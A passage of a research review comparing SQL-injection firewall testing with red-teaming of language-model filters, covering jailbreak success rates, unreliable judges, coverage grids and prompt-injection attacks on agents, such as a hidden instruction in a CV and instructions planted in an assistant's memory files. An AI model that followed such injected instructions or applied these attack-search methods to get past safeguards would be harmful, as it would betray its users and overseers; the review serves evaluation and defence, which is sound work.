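Qu and colleagues tested whether altered payloads still worked by running them on six vulnerable web services they had built. A payload counted as valid only if it produced the same result as the original. All of AdvSQLi's payloads did, but about half of WAF-A-MoLE's had stopped working after four rounds of changes, because the tool edits payloads as plain text and can corrupt a longer word that contains an operator.

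WAF-A-MoLE's successes therefore probably include some payloads that would have done nothing. The same applies to the attacks that Floris and colleagues generated with it, so some of the payloads that ModSecurity missed may have been harmless.

Karakoc and Yilmaz tested the payloads on a database, where 60% to 64% of RADAGAS's payloads ran, compared with 21% to 37% for the baselines. The comparison favours RADAGAS because it tests its payloads on a database as it generates them and rejects those that cause errors. RefleXQLi has no such step, and 27.80% of its payloads ran.

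Bypass rates alone overstate the danger because some payloads that pass the filter don't run. RefleXQLi passed WAF-Brain with 85.77% of its payloads, but only 27.80% ran. If both percentages describe the same payloads, between 13.57% and 27.80% passed and also ran; the paper doesn't report the overlap. For RADAGAS with DeepSeek-R1, the range is 53% to 61%. Even a payload that runs may return no data, so checking that it runs is a weaker test than requiring the same result as the original attack.

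The paper's overall ranking mixes the two measures. Its average "bypass rate" counts the database as an eleventh firewall, so a payload that runs on the database raises the average just as a bypass does. RADAGAS with GPT-4o ranks first, with 22.73%. Without the database, its average falls to 18.6%, and RefleXQLi leads with 20.6%.

Karakoc and Yilmaz also sorted by hand the 813 GenSQLi payloads that had passed ModSecurity at level 1. They found that 11.2% were malformed and that 29.3% merely made a condition always true, which they did not consider a real threat. The second judgement is debatable, because the payload in the hotel example also makes a condition always true, and it returns the whole table. Whether such a payload does harm depends on the query it is inserted into, and a tester can't determine that from the firewall's verdict.

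### Does variety help?

Coverage requires varied payloads, but Karakoc and Yilmaz found little sign that variety also produces more bypasses, although earlier researchers often assumed it would. The correlation between a generator's share of unique payloads and its average bypass rate was −0.09, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one. RefleXQLi and RADAGAS with GPT-4o had similar average bypass rates, even though RefleXQLi never repeated a payload and only 23% of the payloads from RADAGAS with GPT-4o were unique.

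Seven generators are too few to settle the question. Without the database in the averages, the correlation is about +0.23, which is also far too weak to mean anything with seven points. In a comparison of rankings, generators that reused the same short sequences did tend to have more bypasses, but this was one of 24 such tests, and about one in 20 will appear significant by chance.

RADAGAS rejects a new payload if it is too similar to earlier ones, and Karakoc and Yilmaz varied how strict this filter was. Across the 48 settings of RADAGAS, allowing more similarity correlated with a higher average (a correlation of 0.37), which accounts for about 14% of the variation between settings.

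A bypass rate counts close copies of one successful payload as separate successes, so a generator with a lower rate may reveal more distinct weaknesses. No generator did best on every firewall. RADAGAS with GPT-4o had the highest rate on Cloudflare but never got a payload past AWS, where RefleXQLi did best. An owner who tested with only one of these generators could badly misjudge either firewall.

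### From small classifiers to large ones

WAF-Brain and CNN-WAF show that a trained classifier can often miss attacks it should recognise. Qu and colleagues found that a classifier can be right on 99.5% of ordinary requests and still miss attacks found by a search. Language-model filters also learn from examples and apply a threshold, so their owners have reason to test them with a search as well as a fixed list of attacks.

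The rates do not carry over to language-model filters. Qu and colleagues trained their networks on 22,000 to 24,000 requests each, whereas a large language model is trained on an enormous range of text before it is made into a filter. Also, running a rewritten SQL query on a database can confirm that it still has the same effect, but there is no equally reliable check for ordinary language.

Some developers have tried building learned WAFs on language models. The detector in *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* (Musoke and Badii, 2026) combines several classifiers that use text representations from DistilBERT, a small language model. After training on examples of the Fast Gradient Sign Method attack, it kept an accuracy of 99.77% under the same attack. The attack uses the model's internals to change the numbers that represent a text, in a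 single step that should raise the model's error. The changed numbers may not correspond to a working payload, so the result does not show how the detector would withstand a black-box search.

Large models did well on fixed requests in a test by Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They asked four current models whether each request was an exploitable attack, and ran ModSecurity on the same requests:

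| Detector | Attacks detected (of 117) | Harmless requests flagged (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 112 | 23 |
| GLM 5.2 | 115 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 111 | 23 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 112 | 21 |
| ModSecurity, level 1 | 113 | 15 |

The models detected about as many attacks as ModSecurity but raised more false alarms. The harmless requests may have been unusually difficult, since ModSecurity flagged 20% of them at a level that OWASP CRS describes as rarely raising false alarms.

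In a separate task, the same models correctly identified the type of attack for about 97% of disguised payloads, compared with 91% to 93% of plain requests. The disguises apparently made the attacks easier to recognise, though they can have the opposite effect on small classifiers that depend on surface patterns. But Sun and colleagues prepared the disguises in advance and did not adapt them to the models' answers. An adaptive tester might have found more weaknesses, since SQLiGoT withstood random changes but failed against a guided search.

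Eight attacks got past at least one of the models. When Sun and colleagues asked about them differently, all four models correctly identified and explained four of the eight. The models could recognise these four attacks but had judged them not exploitable. Such a filter's verdict may therefore depend on how its owner words the question, and new wording could change what the filter blocks without any retraining.

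## What changes when the input is ordinary language instead of code?

Some practitioners treat a language-model filter as a new kind of web application firewall (WAF). In March 2024, Molteni's *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI* described a planned product as an advanced WAF for applications built on language models. It would sit in front of the model, scan every prompt for signs of an attack and score it from 1 (most likely an attack) to 99. Application owners would then write blocking rules alongside their other firewall rules. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* reported that by August 2025 the product could also block harmful prompts and unwanted topics without changes to the application's code.

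Molteni acknowledged that language makes the job harder. A bank's website accepts a short list of operations, such as checking a balance or making a transfer, and its owner can put controls on each one. A language model accepts anything a person can write, and it usually replies differently each time it gets the same prompt.

### The case against the comparison

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C warns that comparing the two attacks is dangerous.

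Prompt injection can happen when a developer puts instructions and someone else's text into the same prompt. In the NCSC's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score job applications, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. This resembles the attack on the hotel search, in which what the visitor typed became part of the database command.

Injection is harder to prevent in a language model than in a database. A database handles commands and data differently, so a parameterised query can ensure that a visitor's input is treated as data, whatever it contains. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark part of the prompt as data, or train the model to give their own instructions priority. But David C argues that these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none,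 and that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix. The NCSC advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders can always trick into misusing its privileges, and limiting what it can do.

David C also writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites, which is hard to reconcile with its second place in MITRE's 2025 ranking of software weaknesses. But the argument requires only that a complete fix for SQL injection exists, whether or not every developer uses it. A firewall in front of a database can therefore be an extra layer of protection, whereas prompt injection has no complete fix for a filter to supplement.

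A second objection is that an attacker can reword an attack in infinitely many ways, which is why David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases. The problem is worst for filters that match written patterns. A trained classifier may recognise a rewording it has never seen, although nobody can test it on every rewording.

### Injection and harmful requests

Prompt injection is a different problem from a request for harmful content. Injection works by getting the model to treat data as instructions. A user who asks a chatbot how to build a weapon is entitled to give it instructions, but this one asks for something harmful. If someone invented a parameterised query for language models, it would stop the model from following the hidden line in the CV but not from answering the question about the weapon. Molteni's design also separated the two problems, with a score for injection attempts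 and topic tags for unwanted content.

The argument about data and instructions therefore applies only to injection, while the argument about rewording applies to both injection and harmful requests. The rest of this section is mainly about harmful requests, which are also harder for testers to define. In SQL injection, the boundary between data and commands helps define the attack, since input that stays data cannot change what the query does. A harmful request crosses no such boundary, so someone has to decide what counts as harmful.

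### Six assumptions of firewall testing

The firewall testers described so far make assumptions that are reasonable for SQL. The table shows how well each assumption holds for requests for harmful content.

| Assumption | Firewall payloads | Ordinary language |
|---|---|---|
| A grammar yields valid attacks | Largely true, because SQL has fixed rules | False: a well-formed request need not be harmful |
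| Fragments are interchangeable | Often true, because the database treats them alike | Doubtful: meaning depends on order and context |
| Bypasses share surface features | True of the corpora tested | Partly true, among prompts made by the same method |
| Running the payload proves success | True if the tester has a suitable database | False: a person or a model must judge the reply |
| The verdict comes from the filter alone | Usually true | True only if the tester can send text straight to the filter |
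| A finite corpus gives ground truth | True for that corpus | True of the filter's verdicts, but not of the harm |

**Grammars.** A SQL grammar can produce working attacks because SQL's rules determine what the database will run, whereas English grammar determines only whether a sentence is well formed. Even prompts that researchers write by hand as examples of harmful requests may not be harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) examines 160 prompts from an earlier study, which researchers had written to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. In that study, models complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts without any attack, and with up to 94% in some categories.

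Those figures do not necessarily mean that the models were unsafe, because some of the prompts asked for tips on adult dating apps, or how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and answering them would not violate the policies on any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbade, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

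RAT can group the fragments `1=1` and `"a"="a"` because a database evaluates both as true. English phrases that appear in similar contexts may not be equivalent, and reordering the same phrases can change what they do. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa et al., 2026) rearranged 137 harmless how-to procedures so that at least one step in each came before a step it depended on. The wording of every step stayed the same, so a list of fragments would be almost unchanged, but the procedures should no longer work.

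This evidence is indirect because the experiment tested how judges read replies rather than how filters process prompts. It gives a reason to doubt that fragments are interchangeable in ordinary language, but it does not measure how often that assumption fails.

Adaptive random testing and RAT both work because bypasses resemble each other. Jailbreak prompts produced by the same method may also share surface features. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied published attack methods to 417 harmful requests and recorded which prompts each filter flagged. Among prompts aimed at one small open model, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 5% to 86% and Meta's Llama Guard filter flagged 56% to 99%, depending on the attack method.

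Such wide gaps suggest that each method leaves patterns in its prompts that a given filter either detects or misses. A group of similar bypasses may then show which method produced the prompts, but little about which harmful subjects the filter handles badly. RAT's SQL corpus has the same limitation to some degree, because one grammar generated all of it. Xin and colleagues measured detection, not similarity, so it is an inference that prompts made by the same method resemble each other.

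Firewall researchers often send payloads to a dummy application, so that only the firewall can block anything. With a chatbot, the model or another filter may also stop an attack, so a block doesn't necessarily come from the filter being tested. Xin and colleagues found that nearly every attack method could be detected by at least one filter, so earlier studies that attacked models without filters may have overstated the practical danger.

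Testing the layers one at a time does not reliably show how they will perform together. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around a small open model and compared the full stack with predictions based on each safeguard alone. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks succeeded than predicted. The stack also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. One reason such predictions can fail is that some safeguards alter the prompt, so the next one receives different text than it did when tested alone.

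An owner who avoids the problem by sending text directly to one filter learns about that filter, not about the product that contains it.

Amouei and colleagues sent every payload in a corpus to a firewall, so they knew exactly which ones passed. The owner of a language-model filter could do the same with a list of prompts, provided the filter always gives the same prompt the same verdict. But the verdicts would not show which prompts would have drawn a harmful reply, because the model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

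Chouldechova and colleagues show how much this matters. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the 160 prompts, unaltered, to one of the models from the earlier study. The earlier researchers had collected one reply to each prompt and counted 31% as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 50 replies to each prompt, at a setting that makes replies more varied, and counted 83% of the prompts as successful because at least one reply was. They used a different judge, which may account for some of the gap, but the number of replies clearly makes a large difference. Each prompt has some probability of success, so the recorded result depends on how many times the tester tries it.

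### Who decides that an attack worked?

The assumption from firewall testing that fails most completely is that running a payload proves success. A database can't run a paragraph of English, so the oracle that judges success has to be a person, a classifier or another language model.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition, and most of the rest took one from earlier work or left the decision to the judging model. To decide which attacks had succeeded, 39 papers used a specified classifier, 35 used a language model as a judge, 14 looked for phrases typical of refusals and 13 used human annotators. Some papers used more than one method.

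Wan and colleagues then tested eight automatic evaluators from those papers on the same replies. They ran two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, using 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a popular collection. For one attack, the first author also read all 1,040 replies and labelled 48 as successful attacks, 22 from Llama 2 and 26 from Llama 3.

The simplest evaluator counted any reply that contained none of 37 refusal phrases as a success. Three others were classifiers: Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark. The other four used GPT-4o with different instructions. Some were for a yes-or-no verdict and some for a score on a scale, with or without stated criteria for harm. The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the human labels. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

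| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
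| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scale, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, most of them obvious failures. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies labelled as successes.

Overall accuracy hides this problem. OpenAI's moderation service made 80 errors in 1,040 replies, so it was right 92.3% of the time. An evaluator that rejected every reply would have been right 95.4% of the time without finding anything.

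The choice of evaluator could also reverse a conclusion. The human labels showed little difference between the two models. According to the HarmBench classifier, Llama 2 was more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. According to OpenAI's service, Llama 3 was more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 2, and the difference was significant.

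Much of the conflict came from replies about misinformation and weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 labelled successes, and 14 of those 16 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's service raised 34 false alarms on Llama 3, and 32 of those replies contained refusal phrases. Most were refusals to help make bombs or other weapons. The service checks only the reply, not the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

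Even with a single evaluator, the success rate depends on the cutoff. When GPT-4o scored harm from 1 to 5 without stated criteria, counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. The stricter rule has a precedent in the papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed. Harmful instructions are often politely worded, so a classifier trained to detect toxic language can miss them. The one that Wan and colleagues tried flagged three replies, none of which were among the 48 successes.

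### Compliance or harm?

Evaluators sometimes disagree because they measure different things. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether the model did what the request asked from whether the result could cause harm. In one case, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's service flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the yes-or-no judge with criteria treated it as parody.

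The annotators combined both questions according to how severe the request was. For weapons or hacking, a reply that offered steps towards the goal counted as a success even if the steps would not work. For fake news, the reply had to be able to cause harm, so an obvious joke did not count. When the model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then gave a recipe for sauce, the annotator marked the reply as a failure.

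Another annotator might reasonably draw these boundaries differently, and Wan and colleagues do not treat their labels as ground truth. These judgments also depend on what the annotator knows. A programmer can often tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

Wu and colleagues apply a stricter test, which asks whether a reply would actually help someone do what they asked for. Under their definition, a reply must be relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. They built an evaluator called SEAV to check this in four stages:

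1. Split the reply into steps.
2. Search the web for evidence that each step is correct and relevant.
3. Work out which steps depend on others, and check that they come in a possible order.
4. Give the whole reply a score from 0 to 1, and count anything above 0.25 as a success.

They then applied SEAV to multi-step replies that four public datasets had already labelled as successful jailbreaks:

| Dataset | Labelled successes checked | Rejected by SEAV |
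|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0 (0%) |
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 26 (51.0%) |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 15 (22.1%) |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 17 (34.7%) |

Most of the rejected replies contained false claims or faulty procedures. These figures measure disagreement between SEAV and the original labels, and nobody has independently established which was right in each case. SEAV uses a language model at every stage.

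Wu and colleagues also tested evaluators on 154 replies from an experiment in which models deliberately gave convincing but wrong answers instead of refusing. Even SEAV, which was designed to detect false instructions, counted 42.2% of these replies as successful jailbreaks. Five other evaluation methods counted between 57.1% and 95.5%.

The results were similar for the rearranged how-to procedures. Wu and colleagues measured how often a faulty order changed the verdict on procedures that each method had accepted in their original order. StrongREJECT, a popular method that rates how specific and convincing a reply is, changed its verdict on 1.5% of them, and SEAV on 61.0%. A plain language-model judge changed its verdict on 71.9%, but it also changed 26.6% of its verdicts when the new order was still workable, so part of its apparent sensitivity was inconsistency.

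Checking validity is also slow and expensive. Wu and colleagues estimate that checking 1,000 replies costs about $200 and takes nine hours if done one at a time. The web services in Appelt and colleagues' experiments answered each request in less than a second.

A strict definition can hide problems as well as remove false successes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a model should refuse some requests, such as those for biological weapons, and that SEAV would count a wrong answer to one as a failed attack. A tester checking whether the model broke its policy would count the same answer as a success. SQL testers similarly have to decide whether a payload must only run or must also return data, but once they have chosen, they can check the result by running the payload on a database.

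### How accurate are the judges?

Published estimates of judges' accuracy range from excellent to little better than chance. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels. JADES did best on 400 replies from JailbreakQR, agreeing with the labels 92.3% of the time and counting 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successes. It splits each harmful request into smaller questions and marks the answers separately. StrongREJECT agreed with the labels 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%.

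JADES and JailbreakQR come from the same research project, so they may share assumptions about what counts as success. But JADES also did best on a second dataset from another team, where it agreed with the human labels on 95.2% of 330 replies that were not outright refusals. The weakest evaluators did much worse on that dataset than their accuracy suggests. For example, the JailbreakBench judge agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the replies it counted as successes were failures.

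*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse performance. It compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and finds them, on average, only slightly better than chance. On replies to unaltered harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another.

The way replies were selected probably explains much of the contrast with Mu's results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* asked people to label only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. For the accuracy figures, it also balanced the sample between harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would score 50%. Its results therefore show how judges perform on hard cases, while a high average over a mixed set may come mostly from easy ones.

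The same audit found that adding judges does not solve the problem. For some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong, which suggests that they share weaknesses.

Evaluator errors can also make attacks look less successful than they are. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a combination of three automatic evaluators agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 examples. The false alarm rate was 4.6% for one model and less than 3% for the others, but the evaluators missed 33% of the true jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity. A system could therefore look safer in biology partly because the evaluators are worse at recognising harmful biology.

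### What an unreliable judge does to a success rate

The expected effect of these errors follows from a formula that both Chouldechova and colleagues and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use in slightly different notation:

reported rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Here t is the true success rate, s is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

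Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts against each of three filters. The judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 10% of failures, so it is right 90% of the time. These counts are invented:

| | Real successes | Real successes counted | Failures counted as successes | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 50 (5%) | 45 | 95 | 14.0% |
| Filter B | 20 (2%) | 18 | 98 | 11.6% |
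| Filter C | 800 (80%) | 720 | 20 | 74.0% |

For filter A, the reported success rate is almost three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the reported successes are false. If filter B is a repaired version of filter A, the repair removed 60% of the real successes, but the reported rate fell by only 17%. For filter C, the reported rate is too low, because successes are so common that the judge misses more real ones than it reports false ones. For this judge, the two errors cancel out when the true rate is 50%.

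A well-defended system should have a low true rate, so even a small share of false alarms can outnumber the real successes. A perfect filter would have had a reported rate of 10%, only 1.6 percentage points lower than filter B's.

If the tester knows s and f, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

t = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

For filter A this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. In practice, the tester has to estimate s and f from replies that people have labelled. If the tester put f at 12% instead of 10%, the answer would be 2.6%, about half the true rate. In an example from Lee and colleagues with a less accurate judge, it took about 200 labelled replies to narrow the uncertainty interval to less than ten percentage points, which is still far too wide to tell a true rate of 5% from one of 2%.

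A judge's error rates can also differ between the systems being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system, the expected reported rates are 46% and 60%.

The more attempts a tester makes per request, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If every reply is harmless but the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, about 63% of requests will have at least one flagged reply after 100 attempts. A tester who counts one flag as a success would then report a 63% success rate for an attack that never worked. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate relied on many attempts per request, and it had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

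Guided search adds a further risk because it learns from whatever the oracle counts as a success. When ML-Driven or RAT records a bypass, the firewall has at least let that payload through. A search guided by a judge's verdicts can instead learn to produce replies that the judge misclassifies. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat as the attacks were optimised, even for an attack that used a judge's feedback to choose its next step.

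## How has coverage been measured in the red-teaming of language models?

RAT sorts payloads into clusters and uses reinforcement learning to choose which clusters to search. No published study appears to have tested a language-model filter this way. Three searches of arXiv, a preprint server, found none, though they would have missed any study not posted there.

A few studies share one part of RAT's approach. *Red-Bandit* (2025) treats the choice between attack styles as a multi-armed bandit problem, much as RAT treats the choice between clusters, but it tests whole models. Its developers suggest that the styles the bandit settles on can show where a model is weak. Those styles cannot show coverage, because a bandit stops choosing styles that do badly early on. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) is closer to RAT's set-up, with a fixed library of 30 published attacks,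 a limited budget, and a record of what worked that is updated after each harmful request. One of its four test settings includes a detector, which is a kind of filter. Unlike RAT, it ranks attack methods rather than clusters of payloads. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to approximate a filter's decisions.

The published coverage measurements described below all come from tests of whole models or of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using software tools such as email. When an attack fails in such a test, the result does not show which layer stopped it.

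### Grids of risk and style

Red-teamers of language models usually measure coverage on a grid. Each row is a risk, such as fraud, and each column is an attack style, such as role play. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one prompt:

coverage = filled cells / all cells

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used an early coverage grid. It filled the grid by quality-diversity search, which looks for the best solution of each kind instead of a single best solution overall. The grid paired ten risks with ten styles, and each of its 100 cells held one prompt. When the search produced a new prompt for a cell, a judge model compared the replies to the old and new prompts, and the search kept the prompt that drew the more unsafe reply.

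Samvelyan and colleagues tested four small open models. After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 classified about 92% of the prompts in the grid as successful against Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% as successful against Mistral and Vicuna. Each cell holds exactly one prompt, so this success rate also measures coverage. At 92%, about 92 of the 100 cells contained a working attack. An ordinary success rate does not measure coverage because it counts every attempt.

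Those 92 cells may represent fewer than 92 separate weaknesses. The search did better when it could adapt a prompt from one cell to fill another than when it worked on each cell alone, which suggests that neighbouring cells often share a weakness. The labels are also uncertain, because the search recorded each prompt under the risk and style it had requested without checking that the prompt matched them. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this method because a classifier can assign prompts to the wrong cells. One of their two success measures checked that the reply fitted the intended risk, but neither checked the style.

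### Filled cells and working attacks

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, enlarged the grid to 154 cells, with 14 risks and 11 styles. They trained several attacker models, each responsible for some of the styles, and then used other models to label the risk and style of every prompt. The targets were again whole models. The table shows the coverage they measured for their method (QDRT) and some alternatives, including GFlowNets, an earlier training method that rewards variety in the wording of prompts.

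| Source of the prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing collections | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| QDRT | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Rainbow Teaming had filled its own grid completely but filled only 40% to 66% of this one. The new grid had more cells, and a prompt counted for a cell only if the labelling models agreed that it belonged there. The target models and starting prompts also differed, so the grid does not explain the whole gap.

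Coverage in this table includes failed attacks, because the first prompt that fits an empty cell's labels fills it, whether or not the model gave a harmful reply. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the QD-Score, which rates the harmfulness of the reply to the best prompt in each cell from 0 to 1 and adds up the ratings. On Gemma, QDRT filled 98% of the cells but scored 93.9 out of a possible 154, or 61%. The existing collections filled about 18 cells on the same model and scored 2.2, so most of the prompts in those cells had probably failed.

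The scores also depend on the model that labels the styles. When Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the same prompts, QDRT's scores fell by 2% to 10%, but it still scored higher than the other trained attackers. They acknowledge that using another set of styles would also change the scores, and leave that comparison for future work.

### The same tests on a finer grid

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, applied the grid to personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which keep instructions and memories in files between tasks. They crossed 9 risks with 12 attack strategies to get 108 pairings. They ran one set of tests to see whether outside content could plant a harmful instruction in an assistant's files, and a second to see whether an instruction already planted there led to harm.

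Success is easier to judge here than in a chatbot's reply because a program can check whether a file has changed or disappeared. As a test oracle, this check is closer to the database in SQL testing than to a judge model.

Within the first 500 samples, the successful attacks covered more than 65 of the 108 pairings in the planting tests and more than 95 in the others. These 500 are successful attacks according to the paper's text, but generated samples according to its graph. Li and colleagues observe that a generator without guidance tends to return to a few familiar pairings, so they kept count of the samples in each part of the grid and directed the generator towards the emptier parts.

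The fixed benchmark built from the results has 330 cases and covers 100 of the 108 pairings, or 93%. But the attacks were also sorted by the two sets of tests and by five kinds of file, and crossing all four labels gives 9 × 12 × 2 × 5, or 1,080 combinations. Only 300 of the cases carry all four labels, so the benchmark can cover at most 28% of these combinations. Even the covered pairings have only about three cases each on average, too few to estimate a success rate for each pairing.

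### A small grid worked through

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts against a model, spread over three risks and three styles. The counts are invented, and each cell shows successes out of attempts:

| | Style A | Style B | Style C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 720 of 800 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Weapons | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Privacy | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The tester could summarise these results in at least four ways:

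| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 721 of 1,000 (72.1%) |
| Cells tested | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Cells with at least one success | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Average success rate of the nine cells | 10.4% |

The success rate of 72.1% comes almost entirely from one cell, which was easy to attack and received 80% of the attempts. If the owner fixes that weakness and the tester repeats the same attempts, the rate falls to 0.1%. The other cell with a known weakness, which concerns weapons, is unchanged, so the low rate makes the repair look more complete than it is.

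Coverage also depends on how the tester defines the categories, even when the attacks and the model's replies stay the same. A tester who sorted the attacks only by risk would find successes in two of the three rows and report 67%. A tester who split each style in two would have 18 cells. If both halves of style A worked for fraud, successes would fill three of those cells, or 17%. The discovery probability has the same problem, since it also depends on how finely the tester sorts.

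A cell can be vulnerable even if no attack in it has succeeded, because an attack that works 5% of the time has a 28% chance of failing in all 25 attempts. The judge may also have wrongly flagged a harmless reply, so one success doesn't prove that a cell is weak.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, sorted attacks only by threat category. They used six categories and counted a category as covered if at least one prompt scored above a threshold. They required coverage because a tool could otherwise do well by finding many variants of one attack. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, they found 47 vulnerabilities and covered all six categories, though six successes, one in each category, would also have given 100% coverage.

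Other testers measure the variety of what they send. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) describes sets of 120 test scenarios for agents, in which each type of attack makes up 15% to 25% of the set. The average similarity between scenarios must also stay below 0.7, measured by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text's meaning. Testers can check both requirements before sending any attacks, so these checks don't measure how many kinds of attack work.

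### When success and coverage disagree

A test with a higher success rate may find fewer kinds of weakness, as *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) shows by running one testing tool in two ways. They tested agents for prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks in which a program checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. They measured coverage with PIAtlas, a published taxonomy that divides injections into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques according to how the attacker constructs the text. A technique counts as covered if it appears in at least one successful attack.

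Both versions of the tool had up to 529 attempts at each scenario against an agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-35B. One version kept revising a known attack and broke 67.0% of the scenarios, using 20 of the 34 techniques. The other worked through the whole taxonomy before revising its failures. It broke 42.9% of the scenarios but used 31 techniques.

The comparison with two rival tools, both trained before the test, has a similar pattern. The success rates in this table are for equal computing cost, while the coverage figures come from longer runs:

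| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked (of 34) | Sub-techniques that worked (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, revising one attack | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| AutoPI, whole taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |

Climbing the Hill, the attacker with the highest success rate, used the same technique in more than 99% of its successes. Measured coverage also depends on the level of detail. In the last row, the same set of attacks covers 100% of the classes, 91% of the techniques and 59% of the sub-techniques.

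AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because it writes its attacks from the same taxonomy used to score them. Damianakis and Psounis tried to allow for this by labelling every attack from its text alone, ignoring the attacker's intent, and by comparing equal numbers of successes. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average and PIMiner 20.4, a much smaller lead than 31 to 22. They also measured variety with embeddings, which do not use the taxonomy. Over all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were as varied as AutoPI's according to one embedding model and more varied according to another.

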